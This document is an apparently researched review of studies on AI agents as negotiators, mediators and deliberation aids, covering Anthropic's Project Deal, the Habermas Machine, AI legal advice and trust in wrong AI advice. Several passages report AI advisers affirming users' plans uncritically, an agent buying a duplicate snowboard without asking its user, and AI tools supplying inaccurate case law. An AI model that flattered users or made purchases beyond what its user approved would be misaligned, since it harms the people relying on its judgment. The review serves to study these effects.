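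VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents' deals were worth just over $4,000 in total. Agents running on Opus, the stronger model, earned $2.68 more per item as sellers than agents running on the smaller Haiku model, and paid $2.45 less as buyers. These advantages were roughly 12 and 11 per cent of the average price, which was about $22. Such a difference is trivial on a cheap second-hand item, but the same percentage would be a significant sum on a house.

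A better price only transfers money from one person to the other. Opus agents also completed about two more deals each on average than Haiku agents, and may have created value by finding sales that Haiku agents missed. But some of those deals may have replaced sales that another agent would have made, so the market as a whole did not necessarily gain from them.

People with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage, probably because they saw only the deal they got and not the one a stronger agent would have made. A seller who receives $20 for an old lamp can't tell that Opus might have got $23. Users are therefore unlikely to complain about a weak agent or switch to a better one.

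*The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes larger risks. In the research it covers, weaker seller agents made up to 14 per cent less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents. In one example, a buyer had a budget of $500 for an iPhone that normally costs about $1,000, and the buyer's agent bought it for $900. If the phone was worth only $500 to the buyer, the purchase left the buyer $400 worse off than no deal.

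In negotiations with several issues, having the weaker agent does not necessarily leave a user worse off than having no agent. In the machine sale, a much stronger agent might win the buyer 84 points and leave the seller 52, slightly more than the 50 she would get from an even split. But a strong agent could instead persuade her to accept 45, and an experiment that reported only the buyer's advantage would not show whether the seller did better or worse than an even split.

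A new AI delegate may favour one side even if it is offered to everyone on the same terms. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) analysed theoretical models of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, and found that giving people more AI delegates to choose from can greatly change how much each side gets.

### One AI each or one for everyone

People could share one AI instead of each bringing their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) compared these arrangements using five leading models and 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a deadline for adding their work to a software release. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent, and the separate agents could message each other in some cases but not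 in others.

Separate agents produced worse results for the group than the shared agent in all four settings. Without messages, they failed completely in two settings. Messages helped, but the separate agents still did substantially worse.

This is consistent with the chip-trading results. Zhu and colleagues compared using separate delegates with using no AI, while Paliskara and Namchittai compared separate agents with a shared one. Separate delegates may be better than no AI and still miss gains that a shared agent would find. Erdogan and colleagues' comparison of a mediator with direct bargaining suggests the same.

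A shared agent has access to every user's preferences. If one patient needs a morning appointment and another can come at any time, it can immediately give both a suitable slot. Two separate agents might both ask for the morning, one because its user needs it and the other because its user mildly prefers it.

That advantage depends on honest users, since the second patient could also claim to need a morning appointment. A better result for the group can also be worse for one member, who might have done better with their own agent competing for a scarce appointment. A shared agent seems most promising for colleagues planning a project, who have little reason to lie and will have to work together again. For a buyer and a seller, it raises the same problems of secrecy and loyalty as any other shared intermediary.

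### Advice that raises expectations

In legal disputes, an AI working for one side can prevent a deal instead of improving it. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026), an article in the American Bar Association's ABA Journal, reports that more clients are asking AI for legal guidance before they start working with a lawyer. Some may therefore come to their first meeting with firm expectations.

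The lawyers in Law360's account complain about unrealistic expectations and also say that clients' AI tools introduce inaccurate or irrelevant case law. These problems are probably connected, because a client who finds a case with a large award may not realise that it comes from another jurisdiction or was decided on different facts.

Suppose a court would probably award a dismissed employee $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The employee should accept any settlement above $85,000, and the employer should pay anything up to $115,000, so both would be better off settling within that $30,000 range.

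If the employee's AI convinces her that the court would award $120,000, she will refuse anything below $105,000. The two sides can still settle, but the range of acceptable settlements has shrunk to $10,000. If the employer's AI also errs by as much in the employer's favor, predicting an award of only $80,000, the employer will pay no more than $95,000, and no settlement is acceptable to both. Either mistake alone would have left room for a deal, but together they lead to a trial that costs the parties $30,000.

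Accurate advice could instead make people more willing to settle. An employee who had expected $150,000 might learn from an AI that similar claims usually bring much less. Lawyers are less likely to remember such clients as a problem, so lawyers' complaints don't show which effect is more common. Clients who rely heavily on AI may also have been more determined to fight from the start. Researchers could test the AI's effect by asking people to estimate their likely award before and after consulting it, and comparing both estimates with what courts decided in similar cases.

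## Does AI-written consensus show what a group really agrees on?

In deliberation, people exchange reasons about a shared question, such as whether to lower the voting age, and usually produce a statement. Nobody has assigned payoffs to its sentences, so researchers can't calculate a joint gain. The group also has no outside benchmark like the one available to an employee suing over her dismissal, who can compare a settlement with what a court would probably award. Often nobody gives up one thing to get another, and people lose nothing by endorsing the statement, whereas a seller who accepts a bad price loses money.

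To judge agreement, researchers rely on whether people say they support the AI-written statement and whether their opinions have moved closer together. These are weaker signs of agreement than they look, because two people can support the same statement while wanting different things.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Much of the recent debate starts from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on UK residents in 2023. Groups of about five people discussed three questions in an hour without ever talking to each other. Each question went through the following steps:

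1. Each person privately writes an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. The participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and their rankings decide which one goes forward.
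6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The machine drafts revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. Finally, each person chooses between the best first draft and the best revision.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. This is true of the simulated election, where a wrong prediction could eliminate a statement the group would have liked. But people then rank the remaining statements themselves, so a wrong prediction cannot make a statement appear to have support it lacks.

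In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

### What the 2024 experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for its greater length (126 words on average, compared with 105).

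A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements, but found no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. People may therefore have preferred the machine's statements partly because they were better written, even if the machine found no more agreement than the mediators did.

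The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants chose the revision over the first draft 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To check whether people simply preferred whatever they saw last, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants, who ranked revisions that used their critiques above statements that ignored them.

Groups also became less divided. Before and after the session, participants said whether they agreed with a simple position, such as that taxes are too high. The researchers subtracted the percentage on one side from the percentage on the other, so a group of five that split four to one scored 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one person switching in one of every five groups.

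Another 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their groups became no less divided. This suggests the statements did more than pass on other people's views. But these participants wrote no critiques, so the extra thinking involved in writing them may explain part of the difference. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Consulting people privately and then proposing a text may matter more than who writes it.

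### What happened to minority views

About 77 per cent of the discussions began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent, so opinions moved towards the majority overall.

The statements themselves moved the other way, toward the minority view. Tessler and colleagues used software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revisions.

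This is good evidence that the machine did not simply write down what most people thought. It is weaker evidence that dissenters were content, because a statement can describe an objection at length and still recommend what the objector opposes. The measure is also rough, since people's written opinions, placed on this line, had a correlation of only 0.64 with the positions they reported.

### The citizens' assembly

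Most participants in these experiments came from an online recruitment platform. To test a more representative sample, the researchers recruited 200 people through the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies. The sample matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as in the earlier experiments, and their groups again became less divided.

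Opinion across the assembly shifted on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts, although a sample of 200 could be too small to detect a modest effect.

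The assembly's views on asylum shifted in one direction but did not reach consensus. Afterward, about half the members supported the policy and half did not. No comparison group discussed the same questions without the machine, so some of the shift may have come from spending time on the subject.

These repeated tests all come from one team using the same system in one country. The models behind it are also old. In 2024 the researchers found that their small, specially trained model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that is weak evidence of how current models would do.

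### How people can endorse a statement without agreeing

Suppose five residents are discussing whether to close their high street to cars. One candidate statement says to close it, and another says to keep it open. A third says that the street should be safe and pleasant for everyone, with proper regard for local shops. The residents rank the statements as follows:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
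|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Close it | Safe and pleasant | Keep it open |
| Two | Keep it open | Safe and pleasant | Close it |
| One | Safe and pleasant | Close it | Keep it open |

The Habermas Machine combines rankings by the Schulze method, which picks any statement that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. Here "safe and pleasant" beats both rivals by three votes to two, although only one resident ranks it first. All five might also say they endorse it. But if the council then asked whether to close the street, they would split three to two in favour, and the statement would not show either the disagreement or the majority for closure.

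The machine's actual statements probably contained more than this, since outside judges found them informative. But in their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables in stages. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but each stage could also drop a detail that someone cared about.

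The 2024 surveys hint at the same problem in small groups. Participants said in 66.6 per cent of cases that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, and in 60.3 per cent of cases that their view had not changed. These responses must overlap in at least 26.9 per cent of cases, where people preferred the group's wording for a view they said had not changed. Endorsement ratings can't show whether the machine expressed their view better than they could or wrote something broad enough to fit several views.

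*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people use vague wording to win support. In the study, 44 American students wrote policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic or foreign workers. An AI had interviewed 90 people about these subjects, and GPT-4.1 predicted how strongly each would support a student's draft. Students could revise as often as they liked, and those whose policies won the most predicted support earned a $50 bonus.

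Some students could click on each interviewee to hear recorded clips of that person's experiences and reasons. The others saw only the distribution of predicted support. Both groups raised predicted support from about 50 per cent to between 70 and 75 per cent. But one student who saw only the distribution described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" of a statement, and one who had the recordings also noticed that "the less you say, it seems better".

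Statements by students who had the recordings scored higher for overall quality (0.46 compared with 0.35 out of 1), a difference just short of statistical significance. They were clearly better at acknowledging other points of view but not significantly more specific, so hearing people's reasons did not fix the vagueness. The interviewees never voted on the new policies. GPT-4.1 had matched their stated positions on the original questions 82 per cent of the time, but it may have been less accurate on new and deliberately vague wording.

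### Averages and social pressure

Averages can also make a divided group look united. If three residents give a statement 7 out of 7 and the other two give it 3, the average is 5.4. A statement that all five rate 5 has a lower average, although nobody dislikes it. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues explain that an earlier version of their system could either average everyone's predicted ratings or consider only the least satisfied person. People can gain influence by exaggerating their ratings, which is one reason to use rankings. But rankings don't protect a minority either. Under the Schulze method, a statement that three of five people rank first wins even if the other two detest it.

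Social pressure is a separate problem. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote in private, so they had less reason to fear being judged than people in a meeting. But private messages can cause other problems. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 96 Korean participants in groups of three seniors and one junior. In some groups, an AI paraphrased the junior's private messages and mixed them with its own arguments, so nobody could tell who had written what. Participation rose, but the juniors felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors dismissed the messages as coming from a machine, which left the juniors feeling ignored.

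When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and satisfaction improved. But three of the four ratings come from seniors, so an average could easily hide what happened to the junior member.

People may also defer to the AI. Participants in the 2024 experiments knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that the system's apparent objectivity may have affected how people judged the statements. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they suggest that people's trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. It is plausible that the supposed author matters, since people judged the same arms proposal differently depending on whether they thought Gorbachev or Reagan had made it. Researchers could test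 this by showing people the same statement and varying only the stated author.

### Finding agreement or writing it

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have written from AI that generates a consensus statement. They favour discovery, in which a system searches thousands of comments for those supported by people who otherwise disagree. The online platform Polis does something similar by having people vote on each other's statements and grouping people who vote alike.

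One argument is that people often misjudge what their opponents think, and that showing them that both sides already support the same sentence corrects the mistake without having to persuade anyone. In a negotiation, this is like telling a buyer and a seller that they want the same handover location.

Enríquez and colleagues worry that an AI writing consensus statements could manufacture agreement by persuasion, or spare people the work of understanding each other. They also cite research showing that summaries by language models under-represent minority views and change with the order in which the model receives the comments. The Habermas Machine did not under-represent minorities by its designers' measure, but it handled five opinions at a time rather than thousands.

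Other critics question the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for it may work against the free exchange he had in mind. The review also describes Palomo Hernández's point that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for.

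There is still a good case for generated statements. Suppose all five residents would be happier than they are now if the council closed the street only on Saturdays and made the car park behind the shops free. If none of them has thought of this, a search of their comments won't find it. Follett's second window was also a solution neither reader had asked for. Searching existing comments is well suited to finding compatible issues, but trades and added terms often require someone to write something new.

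People can also reject a generated statement. Enríquez and colleagues recommend that AI systems offer several options and have people check whatever the AI writes, and the Habermas Machine does both. Statements written by people can be vague too. If one of the residents had written the "safe and pleasant" sentence, Polis users might have approved it just as widely.

Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a discussion even if they don't agree with all of it. A statement such as "three of us want the street closed, and two fear for their shops" could be accurate and win everyone's endorsement. That result is useful, but it shows that people agree on where the group stands rather than on what to do. Researchers who ask people to rate a statement should therefore specify which kind of endorsement they mean.

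### AI that asks questions before people talk

An AI can also help a group without writing anything for it to endorse. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies by text chat. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

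The table shows how much the gap between a group's two most extreme opinions shrank during the discussion, and how far individuals' opinions moved over the whole experiment. Both use a seven-point scale.

| Preparation | Narrowing of the group's range | Average individual change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Written reflection | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.37 | 0.79 |

Opinions converged most in the chatbot groups, but they shifted in the same direction as in the other groups. In all three conditions, people became more opposed to police use of facial recognition and to work requirements for Medicaid, while their views on funding public broadcasting stayed about the same. This is some reassurance that the chatbot was not steering people.

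The evidence that the chatbot increased convergence is weaker. Each figure in the first column differs significantly from zero, but that doesn't show that the figures differ from each other. Also, before the discussions began, about 30 per cent of people had changed their rating after using the chatbot, compared with 23 per cent after written reflection and 17 per cent after the video, so the groups may have started with different ranges of opinion.

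Li and colleagues have better evidence about the discussions themselves. They scored each message for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments, and about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups did better than the typical video group. The benefit appeared in groups whose members had started on opposite sides. The same model, Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the messages, which might have favoured the chatbot groups. However, its total scores correlated fairly well with people's (0.70).

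Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot also said they understood their opponents' reasons better than people in the other groups did. This could help in a negotiation, where the reason behind a demand often suggests a trade. By the end of the discussion, the advantage was no longer significant, perhaps because the other groups had learned the same things by talking.

### Simulated groups agree too easily

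Even with AI mediation, people have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the remaining limit on scale and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Their agreement would be useful only if the people they represent would also have agreed.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used language-model agents to replay 100 group discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Each agent started with the answer that one real participant had held before the discussion, and the agents then talked. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 per cent ended in full agreement. The simulated versions of these groups did so 85 per cent of the time in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96 per cent in its reasoning mode.

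When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 74 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer, so the agents were not simply better at finding the right one. A puzzle with one correct solution is very different from a political question, so the gap may not be the same size for political questions.

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a group some of the relevant facts about a moral dilemma or news issue, then checked which facts the agents still mentioned after three rounds. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents lost more than half of the important facts, and 73 per cent in the worst case. Groups of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 agents lost between 22 and 38 per cent. Agents can thus converge while losing the facts that made the question difficult.

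These results concern only simulated participants. They are a reason to distrust a consensus among AI representatives, but they don't show that the people who used the Habermas Machine agreed too easily, because those people wrote and judged for themselves.

### Measures that would expose false agreement

Researchers could test a statement by privately asking each person to say in their own words what they think it commits them to, which would take a minute or two. If two residents endorse "safe and pleasant" but one takes it to mean no cars and the other takes it to mean wider pavements, they haven't reached an agreement.

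Researchers could also score how specific a statement is. Ravi and colleagues use a scale from 0 for no clear stance to 3 for several connected details, such as a wage level with different rules for small firms. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly data to study how to measure ambiguity in prescriptive texts. A system that wins 80 per cent support for statements that score 3 has found more agreement than one that wins 90 per cent for statements that score 1. Researchers could also compare the AI's best statement with a deliberately bland one. If people endorse the bland statement just as strongly, their ratings are weak evidence of what they share.

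Researchers should report the minority's ratings separately, along with the lowest rating in each group. They should also record who declined to take part. A statement can have every participant's support because the people most likely to object are absent. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

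The most demanding test is a later choice with consequences. After the residents endorse their statement, the council could give them £5,000 and ask each resident privately how to divide it between barriers for closing the street, wider pavements and cheaper parking. If their answers are closer together than they were before the discussion, and still are a month later, the statement probably reflected a real change in what they wanted. If the two who opposed closure put all the money into parking and the two who favoured it put it all into barriers, the group agreed only on the statement's wording.

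## Can people accept an AI-proposed agreement and be worse off?

Suppose the buyer and seller of the machine have split every issue evenly, for 50 points each, and an AI interviews them to look for a better deal. It gets their priorities backwards, concluding that the seller cares most about the delivery date and the buyer about the payment terms. It proposes the seller's preferred date, the buyer's preferred terms, and the location they both prefer.

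| Issue | Proposed outcome | Buyer, as the AI sees it | Buyer, in fact | Seller, as the AI sees it | Seller, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Seller's choice | 0 | 0 | 40 | 16 |
| Payment terms | Buyer's choice | 40 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Price | Halfway | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Location | Shared wish | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | | 68 | 44 | 68 | 44 |

Each side loses 12 points on the trade and gains 6 from the better location, so both end up 6 points worse off than before. Yet the proposal seems sensible, because each side gives something up and gets something in return.

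Both would refuse if they compared 44 with 50. Without a score sheet, though, they may never make that comparison.

### Proposals that follow an interview

Asking people about their preferences may make them check an AI's recommendations less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with fixed requirements that stayed on the screen. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before an AI recommended a plan. Two of the three plans each person saw broke a requirement. For example, one plan let a person install the lock themselves, as they wanted, but would deliver it in two weeks when the deadline was one.

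People who had answered the questions accepted 52 per cent of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39 per cent among those who had not. Those who had answered also spent less time reviewing the plans (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and were more satisfied with the assistant.

Part of the difference in acceptance is reasonable. The questions let the AI fit its plans to people's preferences, while the other group got random options and so had more reason to ask for changes. The share of faulty plans in which people pointed out the mistake fell only from 38 to 30 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

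A comparison within the group that answered questions is more convincing. These people accepted 60 per cent of plans with a mistake in a part the AI had asked about, but 43 per cent of plans with a mistake elsewhere. An AI that interviews negotiators will usually ask about the issues it then proposes to trade, so people may check those terms least. Its mistakes may also be harder to spot, because the seller has no list on her screen showing that payment matters more to her than delivery.

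### Priorities that move

An AI can record people's stated priorities accurately and still work from the wrong ones, because people's answers can change. Hale and Gratch asked the sellers in their jersey dispute to state their priorities among the four issues before and after the dispute. The rank correlation between the two sets of answers averaged 0.58.

With four issues and no ties, this correlation equals 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared changes in rank. A seller who swaps her top two issues and her bottom two moves each issue by one place, so her correlation is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. If 0.58 is the average of the sellers' individual correlations, the average change was about that large, although some sellers may have changed nothing and others a lot.

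A later change in priorities can ruin a good trade. Suppose the AI correctly learns that the buyer cares most about delivery and the seller about payment, and proposes a deal worth 68 to each. If both later reverse those two priorities, the deal is worth only 44 to each, the same as if the AI had misread them at the start.

How an AI should respond depends on why priorities change. A seller may learn during a dispute that a bad review is costing her more than a refund would. Her later answer is then the better guide, and the AI should ask again before it proposes anything. But she might also give different numbers on two afternoons without having learned anything, because dividing 100 points among four issues is hard. In that case, the AI should avoid trades that help her only if her numbers are exact. If the buyer or the mediator talked her into caring less about the refund, relying on her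 later answer rewards whoever persuaded her.

The figure of 0.58 does not separate learning, noise and influence. When the sellers answered again, they also knew how the dispute had ended, so some may have decided that whatever they had lost never mattered much. Researchers could measure the noise by asking people twice with no dispute in between. They could look for influence by comparing how much answers change after a dispute with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator, and ask again a week later to see which changes last. Bergen and Kraus's comparison of AI and professional mediators suggests that the mediator can make a difference.

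### Trusting a fluent explanation

Someone unsure what a term is worth may rely on the AI's explanation of why it is a good one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested how well people recognise a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the early conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

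When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to trust the helpful model more than the unhelpful one (67 per cent of the time compared with 21 per cent). Without this feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent. Negotiators usually don't get such feedback, because they never find out how the deal they turned down would have worked.

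The questions were difficult, though, and students in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent right when choosing between two answers. Participants therefore had little knowledge of their own to check the model's arguments against. A seller should know more about her own finances than a student knows about an unfamiliar physics puzzle.

People can also decline to decide when they are unsure, but AI seems to make them less willing to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people questions about small visual details in films. The AI used in the study almost always got these questions wrong. The table shows the results of one of the five experiments. In the versions with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents.

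| | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

Financial incentives made people consult the AI a little less often and answer more accurately, but they still did worse than people without the AI. A negotiator who is unsure about a new proposal can keep the existing deal, which is equivalent to answering "I don't know." She is less likely to keep it if an AI's explanation removes her doubts without giving her better reasons.

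Other research also suggests that people can accept bad advice from an AI. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their experiments with 1,372 people, faulty AI advice lowered accuracy while consulting the AI raised confidence, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck in which just knowing that advice came from an AI could make people rely on it too much, even against their own interest.

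But people don't follow everything an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT found their adviser more convincing and trustworthy than those who discussed it with another person did. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could be due to chance.

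This is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks, because the AI hardly pushed anyone. When the AI and human advisers suggested an amount, both averaged about £36. The AI never challenged a plan outright, and it affirmed people's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. Such an adviser may not push a seller into a bad deal, but it probably won't dissuade her if she is already planning to accept one.

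### The pull towards agreement

People accept deals below their walk-away value even without AI. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, Tuncel, Mislin and colleagues (2016) gave people choices in which one option was plainly worse for them. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Getting to Yes Is Easier Than Saying No*, 561 people chose between pairs of payments such as $35 for themselves and $40 for a stranger, or $40 for themselves and $36 for the stranger. They picked the worse option about 15 per cent of the time when the researchers labelled the two "Option A" and "Option B", and about 30 per cent of the time when the labels were "Agreement" and "Impasse".

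In another experiment, people repeatedly divided a fixed number of points. *Negotiation Mistakes*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, reports that the same change of labels raised the share of worse choices from 4 to 25 per cent. MBA students then negotiated face to face, with part of their course grade at stake. In about 75 per cent of the pairs who reached a deal, one person accepted terms that hurt their own interests. That figure excludes pairs who walked away, so it overstates how common the mistake was overall.

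In SMU's *Deal or No Deal* (2015), Robin Pinkley, one of the researchers, says that people were motivated more by avoiding an impasse than by the appeal of reaching an agreement. If so, the risk of accepting a bad deal should be greater when an AI mediates an open dispute than when it proposes changes to a finished deal, because parties who refuse the changes still have an agreement. Pinkley also expects people to accept poor deals more often when a negotiation has more issues and its long-term value is harder to judge. An AI that adds several terms to a simple sale could create both conditions.

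Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson (2010), in *The agreement bias in negotiation*, found that adding a single teammate made negotiators better at avoiding bad deals. The benefit was greatest for the side with the most information to process. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap*, a later version of this research, describes the test as a property sale in which the right outcome was no deal. An AI adviser might help in the same way, but only if it would advise its user to reject a bad deal.

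Experiments seldom test that willingness, because most negotiation exercises steer people towards a deal. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, searched more than 175 teaching exercises and found 3,055 words suggesting agreement and 232 suggesting an impasse. The exercises also usually have a wide range of prices that both sides should accept, whereas the range in car purchases is only about 5 per cent. Many real negotiations end without a deal, including 55 per cent of 25 million on eBay. An AI tested only on such exercises could always recommend agreement and still get good results.

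### Costs that appear after signing

Some terms look harmless until someone has to carry them out. Suppose an AI suggests that the seller of the machine repair any breakdown in the first year in return for an extra $500. If a breakdown has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cost her $8,000, the clause costs her $800 on average, so she should refuse. But nine in ten sellers who accept it will keep the $500, pay nothing and think they did well. Like the participants who got no feedback, they will have little reason to be more wary of the next suggestion.

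How the parties reach a deal can also affect its eventual value. Hart and Schweitzer (2020), in *Getting to less*, compared the work of people who had negotiated a wage with that of people who had received a fixed offer. Across six studies, negotiating could make people see more conflict with the other side and do worse work afterwards, even when the negotiation had room for joint gains. They give the example of a homeowner who bargains down a painter's price and discovers months later that the painter used poor paint.

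Their research does not involve AI, which could either reduce or increase such harm. A private proposal that each side accepts or rejects might spare them an argument and preserve their goodwill. But a seller who later realises that she gave up the payment terms she needed may put less effort into installing the machine, which would also hurt the buyer.

### Has an AI-assisted deal left anyone worse off?

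Researchers have shown that people follow wrong AI advice and end up worse off. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants lost real money, but only a few cents. Other researchers have shown that people accept deals worse than their alternatives. Two people could therefore quite possibly accept the reversed trade, but that remains a prediction.

The main experiments on AI mediation could not have detected whether people accepted agreements that left them worse off. Yang and Nyarko could not score the proposals that people accepted. Hale and Gratch did score the deals, but they counted walking away as zero and no deal could score below zero, so agreeing could never score worse than walking away.

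Project Deal, in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, comes closer. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and in the two that mixed stronger and weaker agents, the people with weaker agents got worse prices. But the employees only exchanged goods based on one version in which everyone had the stronger model, so nobody traded at those worse prices.

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic's researchers admit that a person probably wouldn't have bought a second one. It may well have been a bad deal, but he couldn't refuse it because the agents didn't ask their users to approve purchases.

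### Why satisfaction and value come apart

In Project Deal, people rated the fairness of deals made by the stronger and weaker agents almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Most people judge a deal against what they expected and by how the other side treated them. An AI can therefore raise satisfaction by listening well, even if it finds no hidden value, as Zheng and colleagues' results suggest.

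People can also follow advice without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75 per cent said they had followed its advice, but it did not improve their well-being.

Still, satisfaction sometimes depends on more than price. Anthropic asked participants to rank the versions of the market by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had the stronger agent in one mixed version and the weaker agent in the other, 17 preferred their results with the stronger agent and 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. Some of the 11 may not have noticed that they got worse prices. Others may have cared more about getting a bicycle they wanted than about saving $3 on it.

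Satisfaction can also affect economic outcomes later. If a painter who feels badly treated uses cheaper paint, the contract is worth less to the homeowner. Earlier research by Curhan and colleagues found that people who felt better about one negotiation did better in the next. Researchers who ignore satisfaction would therefore miss some of a deal's value, but if they measured only satisfaction, they could mistake a pleasant conversation for a gain.

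### A higher total with a loser

Even an AI that understands everyone's priorities can harm one side if its goal is to raise the total. Suppose the buyer and seller have split everything evenly except the price, which the seller won outright. The AI could propose either of two improvements to the total:

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing deal | 34 | 66 | 100 |
| Trade and shared location, price halfway | 68 | 68 | 136 |
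| Trade and shared location, buyer's price | 84 | 52 | 136 |

Both proposals raise the total by 36 points, so an AI that maximises joint points would score them equally. But only the deal with the price halfway is a Pareto improvement. With the buyer's price, the buyer gains 50 points and the seller loses 14. The buyer could compensate the seller and still be far ahead, but he isn't obliged to just because the total is higher.

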